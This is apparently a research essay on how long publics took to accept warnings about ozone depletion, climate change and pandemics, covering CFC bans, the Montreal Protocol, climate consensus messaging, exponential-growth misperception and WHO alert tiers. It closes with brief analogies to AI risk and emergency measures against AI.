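A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, gives it up to a free oxygen atom, and can then attack another ozone molecule, so one chlorine atom can destroy a great many of them. Molina and Rowland calculated that the two main CFCs would survive in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years, and that if emissions stayed constant, their concentration would eventually reach 10 to 30 times its level at the time. Other chemists could check this reasoning step by step, so the warning about ozone has a clear date, although nobody had yet observed any ozone loss.

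Many Americans took the warning seriously anyway. At a press conference, Molina and Rowland warned that a 10% loss of ozone could cause as many as 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*). They called for a boycott of CFC spray cans and a ban on them. In June 1975, Oregon became the first state to ban them. The same year, Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would give up CFC propellants, and other companies followed. DuPont was the world's largest CFC producer, and according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), this put as much as a quarter of its CFC business at risk.

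In September 1976, the US National Academy of Sciences upheld the theory that CFCs deplete ozone but advised the government to postpone regulation, according to the New Jersey Institute of Technology's timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*. Regulators proposed a phase-out the next month anyway. Three federal agencies banned CFCs as spray-can propellants in March 1978, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). By then almost every American manufacturer had switched. Consumer purchases suggest that public acceptance in the United States came sometime between 1975 and 1977, but they are rougher evidence than a poll because people also change deodorant to save money or because the shop has changed its stock.

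The case for going further then weakened. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to extend the rules to other uses, after an Academy report had predicted an eventual ozone loss of 16%. New Academy reports in 1982 and 1983 cut the figure to between 2% and 4%, which gave anyone following the best estimates good reason to worry less. The public had lost interest once the spray cans were gone, and the Reagan administration did not want more regulation.

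In May 1985, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published ozone readings from the Halley research station in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*. Ozone is measured in Dobson units, and 100 units correspond to a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure. NOAA, the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, puts early Antarctic spring values at around 300 units. In October 1983 the Halley value fell below 200 for the first time, so a layer equivalent to three millimetres had shrunk to less than two. The three scientists pointed out that models had led people to expect only small changes for at least another decade. Other countries had the same type of instrument in Antarctica, and within months American satellite data showed that the loss covered the whole continent.

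Governments committed themselves to limiting CFCs after the ozone loss was measurable but before its cause was certain. Farman and his colleagues blamed chlorine, but it was still credible that ozone-poor air was rising from below or that the solar cycle was responsible. Scientists were still arguing about this on 16 September 1987, when about two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to cut production and imports of certain CFCs to half their 1986 level by 1998. Just afterwards, results from research flights over Antarctica showed chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the reactions above) and tied the loss firmly to chlorine. The US Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 14 March 1988. A day later, an international panel reported that ozone had also fallen by 1.7% to 3% over the northern hemisphere.

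### What NASA's software did with the low readings

According to a popular story, NASA had satellites over Antarctica but missed the ozone hole because its software threw away readings that looked too low. Some teaching material still repeats it. Lawrence Hall of Science's *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85* tells students that scientists had instructed the computer to ignore readings outside the expected range.

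The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim (1990), in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, tried to find the source of the story that NASA's software had deleted the low ozone readings, and received a letter from Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team. McPeters explained that the software flagged values below 180 units as possibly wrong but did not delete them. The team was months behind and did not process the October 1983 data until mid-1984, when it noticed a sudden jump in flags. It then compared the satellite values with the only Antarctic ground readings it had, which came from the South Pole and showed a normal 300 units. Those readings were wrong because the operators had used the wrong wavelengths. McPeters traced the story to a colleague who had not been working on the data at the time and gave an incorrect answer on a television science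 programme.

Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, add that South Pole readings from October 1984 matched the satellite data, and that the team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference that December, five months before the British paper came out. NASA's scientists have an obvious interest in this account. Farman was more critical, saying in an oral-history interview that about 70% of that October's data had been flagged while "no-one was looking at it". But the surviving conference summary supports NASA's account on the main point.

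The delay had more ordinary causes. The British did not send their Halley readings to the international archive that NASA used for checking. In October 1983 Jonathan Shanklin, one of the three British authors, wrote to NASA to ask whether satellites could confirm values of around 200 units, but the letter went to a centre that did not handle the satellite data, and there is no record that it reached the right team. Japanese scientists reported low values from their own station in 1984, but hardly anyone noticed. Gavin Schmidt (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, blames poor communication between isolated groups and thinks that today's open satellite data would have exposed the problem much sooner. Disclosure can therefore shorten the research period even if the public never looks at the data. AI developers that keep their test results private isolate one another and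 outside researchers in much the same way.

### Climate change since 1896

The dates for climate change are harder to establish. Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that carbon dioxide from burning coal would warm the planet, but he thought this would happen slowly and be rather pleasant, so his calculation was more a prediction than a warning. A better date for the warning is 1965, when President Johnson's science advisers told him that rising carbon dioxide might noticeably change the climate by 2000 and that the changes could be harmful.

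By then Charles David Keeling had been measuring carbon dioxide for seven years. He started in March 1958 on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii, where he found about 315 parts per million, and he soon showed that the level was rising every year. In 2024 it averaged nearly 425. Keeling's record has almost all the qualities of a good public risk indicator. It is a single rising number, the data are open, and stations elsewhere get the same result. But it tracks the cause of the danger, and people cannot tell from a 35% increase in an invisible gas what will happen to them.

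In 1979 a National Academy panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The report's foreword warned that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late". The best estimate in 2021 was still 3°C. The Academy's forecasts of ozone loss, meanwhile, fell from 16% to below 4% within a few years. The steadiness of expert estimates therefore doesn't explain why governments acted on ozone first.

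Most Americans heard of global warming around 1988. In a review of polls, Matthew Nisbet and Teresa Myers found that the share who had heard of the greenhouse effect rose from 39% in 1986 to 74% in 1990. On 23 June 1988, during a severe drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99% confident the warming was real and not a natural fluctuation. Many of his colleagues thought he had gone too far. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up that year to assess the science, wrote in its first report in 1990 that the warming so far could still be largely natural. Scientists had settled the cause of the ozone hole in about two years, but the IPCC's confidence about the cause of warming grew gradually, with each report. In 1995 it found a "discernible human influence", in 2001 it judged that greenhouse gases had likely caused most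 of the recent warming, and in 2007 it put the probability above 90%. In 2021 it called the human influence unequivocal.

American opinion followed unevenly. In Gallup polls, 61% of Americans blamed human activity more than natural causes for global warming in 2001, but only 50% did in 2010 and 65% in 2016. Surveys by Yale and George Mason universities show a similar dip, from 57% in late 2008 to 47% in early 2010, then a recovery to about 60%. The date of public acceptance could be 2001, or the mid-2010s if acceptance requires a lasting majority.

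| | Ozone depletion | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 1974 | 1965 |
| Measurement | 1985 (CFCs in the air: early 1970s) | 1995 to 2007 (carbon dioxide in the air: 1958) |
| Acceptance by most Americans | About 1975 to 1977, going by sales | 2001, or the mid-2010s for a lasting majority |
| First binding measures | Oregon's ban (1975), US ban (1978), Montreal Protocol (signed 1987, in force 1989) | Finland's carbon tax (1990), Kyoto Protocol (signed from 1998, in force 2005) |

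By these dates, the recognition lag in the United States was up to three years for ozone and at least 36 years for climate change. Americans gave up CFC spray cans about ten years before anyone measured a loss of ozone that outsiders could check, so that measurement cannot have persuaded them.

### A shield with a hole in it

The sociologist Sheldon Ungar's explanation, in *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000), does not depend on people knowing much science. He argued that the ozone threat caught on because it fitted simple metaphors from popular culture and created a "hot crisis", an immediate and concrete risk that mattered in everyday life. Climate change did neither. According to a Vice article on his work, the press routinely presented the ozone layer as a shield, and people who have seen science-fiction films know that a failing shield means danger.

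Ozone depletion also posed a personal risk, skin cancer, and people kept the aerosol sprays that contributed to it in their bathrooms. Climate change isn't linked as directly to a personal harm or a household product. Heatwaves are concrete, but people have always experienced them, and AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) finds mixed evidence on whether extreme weather makes people more concerned about the climate.

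Ungar's argument fits the late 1980s well. The New York Times published a satellite map of the depleted region in November 1985, and Maxwell and Briscoe think the image of a hole attracted attention that a declining trend could not have. The argument fits the 1970s less well, because the boycotts came before there was a hole to show. The idea of a shield, the cancer risk and the link to spray cans were already familiar by then, and they seem to have been enough to prompt the boycotts.

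People learned fairly little from these images. According to *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?*, eight out of ten Spaniards think the ozone hole is the key physical cause of climate change, which science has never confirmed. The Open University describes the same confusion in research on how people learn from the news, although the press had not made the claim. But Pongiglione (2012), in *The key role of causal explanation in the climate change issue*, argues that understanding the causes mattered in the ozone case. Few people could have explained what chlorine does to ozone, but both accounts can be right if people only needed to understand that using spray cans could lead to skin damage.

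In *On the Sources of Ordinary Science Knowledge and Extraordinary Science Ignorance*, the Yale law professor Dan Kahan argues that people rely on far more science than anyone could verify, but usually come to agree with the best evidence because they are good at working out whom to believe. On this view, the ozone case is closer to the norm, and climate change is the exception that needs explaining.

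The hole probably did more to make the treaty stricter than to bring it about. Thirty-four countries agreed on the Vienna Convention, the framework agreement for the Montreal Protocol, in March 1985, two months before the Halley paper appeared. AI Impacts nevertheless lists the convention as a result of the discovery. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, later wrote that the Montreal negotiators had set the hole aside because nobody could yet explain it. Bhartia and McPeters note that plans to phase out the chemicals were older than the discovery, though they have no doubt that it helped the public and politicians accept the phase-out. Maxwell and Briscoe give the discovery more credit, arguing that it broke a political stalemate in 1986. In 1990, with the cause settled, governments replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000.

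### Cheap substitutes and a willing producer

Sunstein argues that the United States supported the Montreal Protocol and rejected Kyoto because it compared the costs and benefits to itself. Public understanding plays little part in his explanation. The EPA estimated that the Montreal Protocol would bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing skin cancer deaths, at a cost of about $21 billion. On those figures, the country would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country did. For Kyoto, an influential estimate by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer put the costs to the United States at $325 billion and the benefits at $12 billion.

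The environmental lawyer Magraw (2008) objected that cost-benefit analysis cannot meaningfully be applied to climate change, and that Sunstein had underestimated how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion and how much more extensive the remedies must be. This objection concerns whether the cost-benefit calculations for Kyoto were right, whereas Sunstein claims only that officials believed them. He takes no position on whether the United States should have ratified the protocol.

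A comparison between countries supports him. Orszag and Dinan (2008), in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, discuss his observation that the United States led on ozone and resisted on climate, while Britain did the reverse. Both governments had the same scientific papers, and British scientists had discovered the ozone hole. If legibility had decided how governments responded, the two countries should have behaved alike. Part of the difference came from their chemical companies. After the American spray-can ban, European producers such as Britain's ICI kept selling CFCs for aerosols and gained market share.

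Comparing CFCs in spray cans and refrigerators in the United States is an even better test, because the public was the same and the chemicals and the evidence against them were much the same. Spray can manufacturers could replace the propellant easily, and the alternatives were so much cheaper that Mexico's aerosol industry switched on its own initiative. American manufacturers abandoned CFC sprays within three years, and the government banned them at little cost. Refrigeration and air conditioning had no ready substitute, and those industries disputed the science and resisted regulation until the late 1980s.

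Cost also explains much of DuPont's behaviour. In 1975 the company promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. At the same time, its spokesmen warned that the industries involved contributed more than $8 billion a year to the economy and employed over 200,000 people. By the late 1970s its chemists had identified several substitutes, but these were too toxic or too expensive to compete, and DuPont stopped funding the research. In 1986 two of its scientists calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario, and that September the company announced its support for international limits. In March 1988 it announced a complete phase-out, less than a week after the same scientists recommended one to its managers.

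DuPont maintained that it had simply followed the science, but Maxwell and Briscoe point out that it also stood to gain. CFCs had become a poor business, whereas the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and only a few large companies could make them. Customers would buy the substitutes only if governments restricted CFCs. Consumers would hardly mind the higher price, because the chemical made up a small part of the cost of a refrigerator.

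Public pressure had helped make DuPont readier to give up CFCs. Consumers boycotted aerosol deodorant in 1975, and the collapse of American aerosol sales that decade left producers with too much capacity and kept CFC prices flat for more than ten years. The boycotters could not have planned it, but they made the 1987 treaty cheaper for industry. The legibility of the danger and the cost of the remedy are therefore not fully separate explanations.

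Climate change offered far fewer such opportunities. For most of the period, nearly everything people did depended on fossil fuels, and the companies selling them had no profitable replacement ready. Among emergency measures against AI, delaying a release is comparable to the spray-can ban, while closing computing centres is closer to giving up coal in a week.

### Organised doubt and party loyalty

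Ozone scientists also faced organised doubt, which is a popular explanation for the slow response to climate change. CFC manufacturers paid for full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the findings, and a trade magazine suggested that Molina and Rowland were agents of the KGB, the Soviet secret service. The industry also spent at least $20 million on real research over the years. Andersen and colleagues think the campaign achieved relatively little because the most trusted scientists made an extra effort to explain their results to companies and governments. All four authors worked to carry out the treaty, so they may be inclined to credit their own side.

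The campaign against climate science lasted longer than the one against ozone science and had a much larger industry behind it. In 2023 Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared the projections that scientists at the oil company Exxon (later ExxonMobil) made between 1977 and 2003 with the warming that followed. They found that 63% to 83% of the projections were accurate, and that the average projection was about 0.2°C of warming per decade. Insiders had good evidence that the public could not see, while the company's public statements over much of that period stressed how uncertain the science was.

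Partisanship does not explain why the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, though it can help to explain why American acceptance of climate change fell back after 2008 and why later laws failed. The Senate was unanimous on both ozone and climate. In 1997, before the Kyoto conference, it voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that spared developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. That year, about half of Republicans and half of Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, roughly four in ten Republicans and three in four Democrats said so. Partisanship reduces legibility because each side stops trusting the people who check the data, even though the data stay as open as before.

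### Telling people that scientists agree

If doubt and partisanship had hidden the experts' agreement, telling people about it should undo some of the damage. Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested this in the United States in 2015. About 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, but the 1,104 participants put the figure at roughly 67% on average. Most then saw a message giving the true figure, and the rest did not. The message raised people's estimates by about 13 percentage points.

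The researchers called perceived agreement a "gateway belief". In their statistical model, people who raised their estimates of it also became slightly more convinced that climate change is happening, that humans cause it and that it is worrying, and those changes were associated with slightly more support for action. Kahan reanalysed the data in 2017 and argued that the message had changed very little besides the estimates, because people who had seen it were scarcely more supportive of action than people who had not. The dispute is about method. People who change one survey answer tend to change related ones too, so a chain of linked changes can look like cause and effect even when the message has almost no effect on support for action. A larger American experiment by van der Linden's group in 2019, with 6,301 people, raised the estimates by about 16 points, but the effects on other beliefs,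 worry and support for action were again much smaller.

A 2024 experiment led by Bojana Većkalov and co-authored by van der Linden tested a message about scientific agreement on climate change with 10,527 people in 27 countries. The message raised estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. At that size, a random person who saw the message would give a higher estimate than a random person who did not about 63% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The effect on beliefs about climate change was between 0.06 and 0.10 standard deviations, or about 52% to 53%. Worry rose by a statistically uncertain 0.05, and support for public action did not rise directly. Adding that 88% of scientists consider climate change a crisis made no further difference.

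The message worked better on people who leaned to the right or had less trust in climate scientists, partly because their initial views were further from it. This counts against the fear that such messages only harden opposition. The participants were recruited online and were not representative of their countries, and they saw the message only once, so years of repetition might do more. Still, ozone's early success did not depend on such a message, since shoppers were already changing brands when the Academy's scientists advised waiting.

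Somebody can accept that scientists agree about global warming and still oppose a petrol tax, so the lack of effect on policy does not mean that the message failed.

### Misjudging what other people would accept

Many people who would accept a climate measure think most others would not. In a study published in 2024, Peter Andre and colleagues asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and 69% said yes. On average, people guessed that 43% of their fellow citizens would do the same, and the average guess was too low in every country. The survey also found that 89% wanted their government to do more.

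Gregg Sparkman and colleagues had found an even wider gap in the United States in 2022. Between 66% and 80% of Americans supported major climate policies, but people estimated that only 37% to 43% did. A politician who shares this misperception may drop a measure that voters would have accepted. The misperception may also discourage voters, because people in the study by Andre and colleagues were more willing to contribute if they thought others would. People therefore need to see each other's views as well as the evidence, and publishing good polls is a cheap way to show them.

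The gap may also exist because people overstate their willingness to pay, since saying yes to a pollster costs them nothing. People who judge their neighbours by what they do may therefore have a fair idea of how many would pay.

The record of actual measures partly supports that reading. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than 60% between 1990 and 2024, while most people came to accept the danger. In Washington State, one of the more environmentally minded parts of the United States, 59% of voters rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and 57% rejected a carbon fee in 2018. The legislature passed a law in 2021 that made large polluters buy permits. When opponents put its repeal to a vote in 2024, 62% of voters chose to keep it. The proposals differed, and by 2024 the permits were paying for buses and other things people liked, so the three votes do not prove that consent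 is easier to get afterwards. They do show that a public can reject a costly measure in advance and later vote to keep a similar one.

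## What did pandemics show about warning the public in time?

In early 2020, about ten weeks after the first reports of a new disease, people in many countries accepted restrictions that cost far more than any carbon tax. British economic output fell by about a fifth in April alone, and most Britons supported the measures that caused much of the fall. So a high cost doesn't always stop the public from accepting a measure, though the comparison of ozone with climate change might suggest that it does. But acceptance came late. The UK's official COVID-19 inquiry concluded in 2025, based on modelling, that a lockdown a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. It also said that Britain might have avoided a compulsory lockdown if the government had taken milder steps sooner.

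### From Wuhan to the first lockdowns

On 31 December 2019 the health authorities in Wuhan, a Chinese city of 11 million people, reported 27 cases of pneumonia with no known cause. A team in Shanghai led by Zhang Yongzhen soon sequenced the virus's genome. A colleague posted it online on 11 January with Zhang's agreement, although the Chinese government had told laboratories not to publish. China officially shared the sequence the next day. On 13 January the World Health Organization (WHO) published a test designed by a Berlin laboratory. Laboratories anywhere could then find out who was infected without relying on China's reports.

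Experts took longer to agree on how serious the outbreak was. According to WHO's timeline, a mission to China reported on 22 January that the virus was spreading between people in Wuhan, but that more investigation was needed to determine how widely. WHO's outside emergency advisers met that day and the next but could not reach a consensus on whether the outbreak was an international emergency. The rules let them answer only yes or no, and they asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. China sealed off Wuhan on 23 January. On 30 January WHO declared a "public health emergency of international concern", the highest alert it is obliged to declare, according to Clift's *Coronavirus* (2020).

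The figures outside China did not look like an emergency. Channels TV's *Ten key moments in WHO's Covid-19 response* (2021) gives 82 confirmed cases and no confirmed deaths across 18 other countries. Most governments waited, and an independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 called February a lost month. WHO first described the outbreak as a pandemic, a term with no legal force, on 11 March. Even then, according to Gulf News' *Coronavirus*, four countries accounted for 90% of the cases and 81 countries had reported none. Italy had announced the first national lockdown on 9 March. Spain followed on 14 March, France on 17 March and Britain on 23 March.

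Americans' concern rose more as the virus spread than when officials raised the alarm. In the first half of February, after the emergency declaration, Gallup found that 36% of Americans worried that they or a relative would be exposed. In the first half of March, 60% did. In Britain, the Cheltenham horse-racing festival drew a total attendance of about 250,000 between 10 and 13 March. On 17 and 18 March, 77% of British adults told an Imperial College survey that they were worried about the outbreak. YouGov found that 93% supported the lockdown on 24 March, the day after the prime minister announced it.

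Many people also changed their behaviour before anyone ordered them to. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone data to track visits to American businesses that spring. Visits fell by 60%, but legal restrictions accounted for only 7 percentage points of the fall.

A reasonable warning date is 24 January, when Chinese doctors described the first 41 hospital patients in The Lancet and noted the virus's pandemic potential. The measurement had come eleven days earlier, with the Berlin test. China's first binding measure came a day before the warning, and most of the public in Britain and the United States had accepted the danger by mid-March. The recognition lag was about seven weeks, against at least 36 years for climate change, but something that doubles every three days grows more than 65,000-fold in seven weeks. Experts had also warned for decades that some new virus would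 cause a pandemic, and counting from then would make the lag much longer.

### Why people misread fast growth

Suppose a country has 100 cases and the number doubles every three days. After *t* days it has 100 × 2^(*t*/3) cases. The total reaches 3,200 after 15 days, 51,200 after 27 days and 102,400 after 30 days, so half of the month's total arrives in the last three days. Somebody who saw 100 new cases in the first three days and expected the same number every three days would predict a total of only 1,100 by day 30. If a measure could stop the growth completely, introducing it three days later would double the number of people infected.

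In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a rising series of numbers, such as an index of pollution, and asked them to continue it by intuition. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) described the error with a simple model. When the true series multiplies by e^*b* at each step, people multiply by roughly e^(*βb*), with *β* typically below 0.2. Someone with a *β* of 0.2 would treat a doubling as growth of about 15%, and would expect 100 cases to become about 400 after ten doublings. Showing people more of the series does not correct the error, so publishing daily case counts may not either.

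*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three American experiments from the second half of March 2020. They tested whether correcting people's misperceptions of exponential growth would make them more willing to accept restrictions. In the first, participants estimated the number of US cases for each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth by 46% on average. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals, at a time when President Trump was playing the virus down.

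In the second experiment, half of the participants first read a short warning that cases were doubling every three days and that many people forget this. In the third, everyone knew the doubling time, but half had to work out the number of cases two weeks ahead in three-day steps. Their final estimates were 173% higher than the others'. Participants who read the warning or took the steps also supported social distancing more, and the differences were unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.019 and 0.024).

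A German replication that November suggests a narrower effect on support. In *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021) gave a similar exercise to about 120 political science students, who had heard about exponential growth in the news for months. The steps raised the average estimate by 142%. They also raised approval of limits on private meetings, but had no clear effect on approval of closing restaurants, compulsory masks or part-time schooling, though the sample was small. Jäckle and Ettensperger also reanalysed the American data and suspect that 10% to 15% of those participants answered carelessly, which would have pushed the estimates up.

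Changing the question may work better than teaching people about exponential growth. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) gave 459 Swiss students a scenario with 974 cases, in which distancing would lengthen the doubling time from three days to eight.

| How the students heard about the growth | What they had to estimate | Correct answer | Median answer |
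|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day, slowed to 9% | Cases avoided in 30 days | About 986,000 | 8,600 |
| Doubling every 3 days, slowed to every 8 | Cases avoided in 30 days | About 984,000 | 82,000 |
| 26% a day, slowed to 9% | Days gained before a million cases | About 50 | 60 |
| Doubling every 3 days, slowed to every 8 | Days gained before a million cases | About 50 | 50 |

The students in the top row missed more than 99% of the benefit, while the typical student in the bottom row got it right. Knowing that other people underestimate exponential growth did not stop the students from underestimating it themselves. A public notice about any fast-growing danger should therefore include the doubling time and the number of weeks a measure would gain.

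Graphs are harder to get right. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* found that people predicted the course of an epidemic better from a graph with a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step up the axis multiplies the number by the same amount. But when Alessandro Romano and colleagues showed Americans a graph of COVID-19 deaths in 2020, only 41% of those who saw a logarithmic version could say which of two weeks had more deaths, compared with 84% of those who saw an ordinary one.

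People can also support restrictions without understanding how fast cases grow. In *What Makes Young People Think Positively About Social Distancing*, a survey of German students, 39% strongly underestimated the number of cases in an exercise. Yet in two of three stories about people breaking the distancing rules, more than 80% found this unacceptable. They may have relied on people they trusted, as Kahan would expect, or on pictures from Italian hospitals.

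### The pandemic of 2009

WHO had faced the opposite complaint in 2009, when critics accused it of raising the alarm over a fairly mild disease. A new H1N1 influenza virus, known as swine flu, appeared in Mexico and the United States that April. WHO used a six-phase scale at the time, and on 11 June it declared phase 6, a pandemic. Doshi's *The elusive definition of pandemic influenza* (2011) explains that the phases tracked how far a virus had spread, not how ill it made people. Phase 6 required community outbreaks in at least two of WHO's world regions, which a mild virus could cause as easily as a deadly one. Anyone used to hurricane categories, which rise with wind speed, could easily have taken phase 6 to mean the deadliest kind of outbreak.

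From 2003, WHO's web page on pandemics said that they cause "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO deleted the phrase on 4 May 2009, after a CNN reporter asked about it, and declared the H1N1 pandemic five weeks later. The Council of Europe later cited the deletion as evidence that WHO had changed its definition in order to declare a pandemic. WHO replied that the phrase had been a description, not a definition. Doshi thinks both sides were partly right, because WHO had never formally defined pandemic influenza but had loosened its criteria. The 2005 guidelines required a new subtype of the virus, which H1N1 was not, whereas the 2009 guidelines accepted a new mixture of genes from existing viruses.

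Kelly objected in *The classical definition of a pandemic is not elusive* that epidemiologists already defined a pandemic as an epidemic over a very wide area that usually affects many people, and that this definition had never included severity. That is a fair point about epidemiology, but ordinary people had spent years hearing about the 1918 pandemic, which killed tens of millions, and they expected another like it.

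Governments had spent heavily on the same expectation. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine but vaccinated about six million people. A later estimate put worldwide deaths in the first year at about 150,000 to 575,000, roughly as many as ordinary influenza kills in a year, although the victims in 2009 were much younger. WHO kept the names of its emergency advisers secret at the time, which fed suspicion that drug companies had influenced the decision. A review committee found no evidence of wrongdoing but urged WHO to appoint its experts more openly. Margaret Chan, WHO's director-general, told the committee that the phases were supposed to raise preparedness gradually without alarming people, but had had the opposite effect.

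In 2013, WHO replaced its six pandemic phases with four: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition, according to Medical Xpress (2013). WHO left governments to assess the risk in their own countries, and in 2017 it added a separate assessment of severity. These changes did not affect the yes-or-no emergency declaration WHO makes under a treaty, the International Health Regulations. The Regulations did not define a pandemic when COVID-19 emerged, according to Think Global Health.

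Amendments that took effect in most countries in September 2025 created a higher tier, the "pandemic emergency". To qualify, a disease must require rapid international action. It must also be spreading widely between and within countries, overwhelming health systems and causing serious social and economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so. WHO can therefore use the top tier before the damage is visible. It still cannot order a lockdown, and South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, stresses that the amendments give WHO no new powers.

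The new design had an early test in May 2026, during an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. The Congolese government declared the outbreak on 15 May. By the next day, Ituri province had eight laboratory-confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, according to African Business' *WHO declares Ebola outbreak an international health crisis* (2026). WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), a statement dated 17 May, declared an international emergency but said the outbreak did not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency. The expert committee gave its advice afterwards, in WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). In January 2020, WHO had waited a week for its committee to agree. The two tiers let WHO raise the alarm quickly and also tell people in other countries that this was not another COVID-19,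 although it is too early to know whether they understood the difference.

### When a warning works

A successful measure removes the evidence that it was needed. If the country with 100 cases slows the doubling time to six days, it has 3,200 cases after a month and never sees the other 99,200. A citizen who compares the closed shops with 3,200 cases may reasonably feel that the government overreacted. Epidemiologists and journalists called this the prevention paradox in 2020. (The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose had coined the term in 1981 for something else, a measure that greatly benefits a population but offers little to each person in it.)

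Christian Drosten, the virologist whose Berlin laboratory designed the first Covid-19 test, complained in April 2020 that many Germans saw him as the man who was crippling the economy. Germany had come through the first wave better than most of Europe. Jäckle and Ettensperger suggest that this success and low case numbers in the summer may have made it harder for politicians to argue for new restrictions in the autumn. Surveys at the time found that Germans largely accepted the existing measures but thought they were enough to prevent exponential spread. This is consistent with successful prevention making the threat seem smaller, but people could have misjudged the second wave for other reasons.

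People who stay healthy in a pandemic can't easily tell whether their government averted a serious danger or the danger was never serious. Comparing countries that acted differently can help. By the end of June 2020, Sweden, which had avoided a lockdown, had recorded more than 500 COVID-19 deaths per million people, and Norway fewer than 50. But from 2020 to 2022, Sweden's excess mortality (deaths above the normal level) was among the lowest in Europe. Even with dozens of countries to compare, researchers still disagree about how much the first lockdowns achieved.

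### Trust, and how consent wore away

In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States as the country best prepared for a pandemic. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, compared infections and deaths in 177 countries up to September 2021, after adjusting for factors such as age, income and altitude. They found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either outcome. Countries where people trusted the government, and especially where they trusted one another, had fewer infections. If trust was the cause, raising trust in government everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have prevented about 13% of the world's infections, and doing the same for trust between people would have prevented about 40%.

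Those percentages hold only if trust itself lowered infection rates. Trusting countries also tend to have less inequality and corruption, and the adjustments left about 60% of the variation in infection rates unexplained. It is also unclear how trust worked. It was associated with higher vaccination rates in the richer countries, but Bollyky and colleagues found that larger reductions in people's movements were associated with low corruption and not with trust. In the German student experiment, those who trusted other people less were more in favour of contact restrictions, perhaps because they did not expect others to be careful without a rule. So trust may reduce the need for compulsory measures more than it increases support for them.

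Support for restrictions faded unevenly. In a study of 14 countries, Anna Petherick and colleagues found that people reported less physical distancing as 2020 went on, while mask wearing, which is much less of a burden, became more common. Some of the decline came from how governments behaved. In May 2020 British newspapers reported that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had driven about 260 miles from London to Durham during the lockdown. Many people no longer believed that the rules applied to everyone. Daisy Fancourt and colleagues, who were surveying about 40,000 people at the time, found that confidence in the government's handling of the pandemic dropped sharply in England, with no comparable fall in Scotland or Wales, whose own governments ran the response there.

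Opponents of the law behind many of Switzerland's COVID-19 measures forced three national votes on it. Voters upheld it each time, with 60% in favor in June 2021, 62% that November and 62% in June 2023. By the time they voted, the Swiss had lived with the measures and could judge the burdens for themselves. This was full consent, because voters could have rejected the law, but the first vote came more than a year after the first restrictions. Regular votes may also have helped keep support steady, although the Swiss already had high trust in their institutions.

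### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI capabilities can also rise faster than people expect. OpenAI's best capture-the-flag score nearly tripled in three months of 2025, and anyone who had planned for steady progress would have been badly wrong. But AI progress resembles an epidemic only loosely, because a percentage score cannot keep doubling and no single number tracks AI danger as case counts track an epidemic. People may misjudge AI progress in the same way they misjudge other growth, but this is only a plausible guess, since the experiments on growth used infections, pollution and similar quantities.

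Early action against AI will look excessive, as early lockdowns did, because people don't see the disasters it prevents. No disaster followed the US government's order against two Claude models in June 2026, which could mean that the order worked or that the danger was never real. Such questions may be harder to settle for AI than for COVID-19, because if a company withdraws a model everywhere, no country can serve as a comparison the way Sweden did when it avoided a general lockdown.

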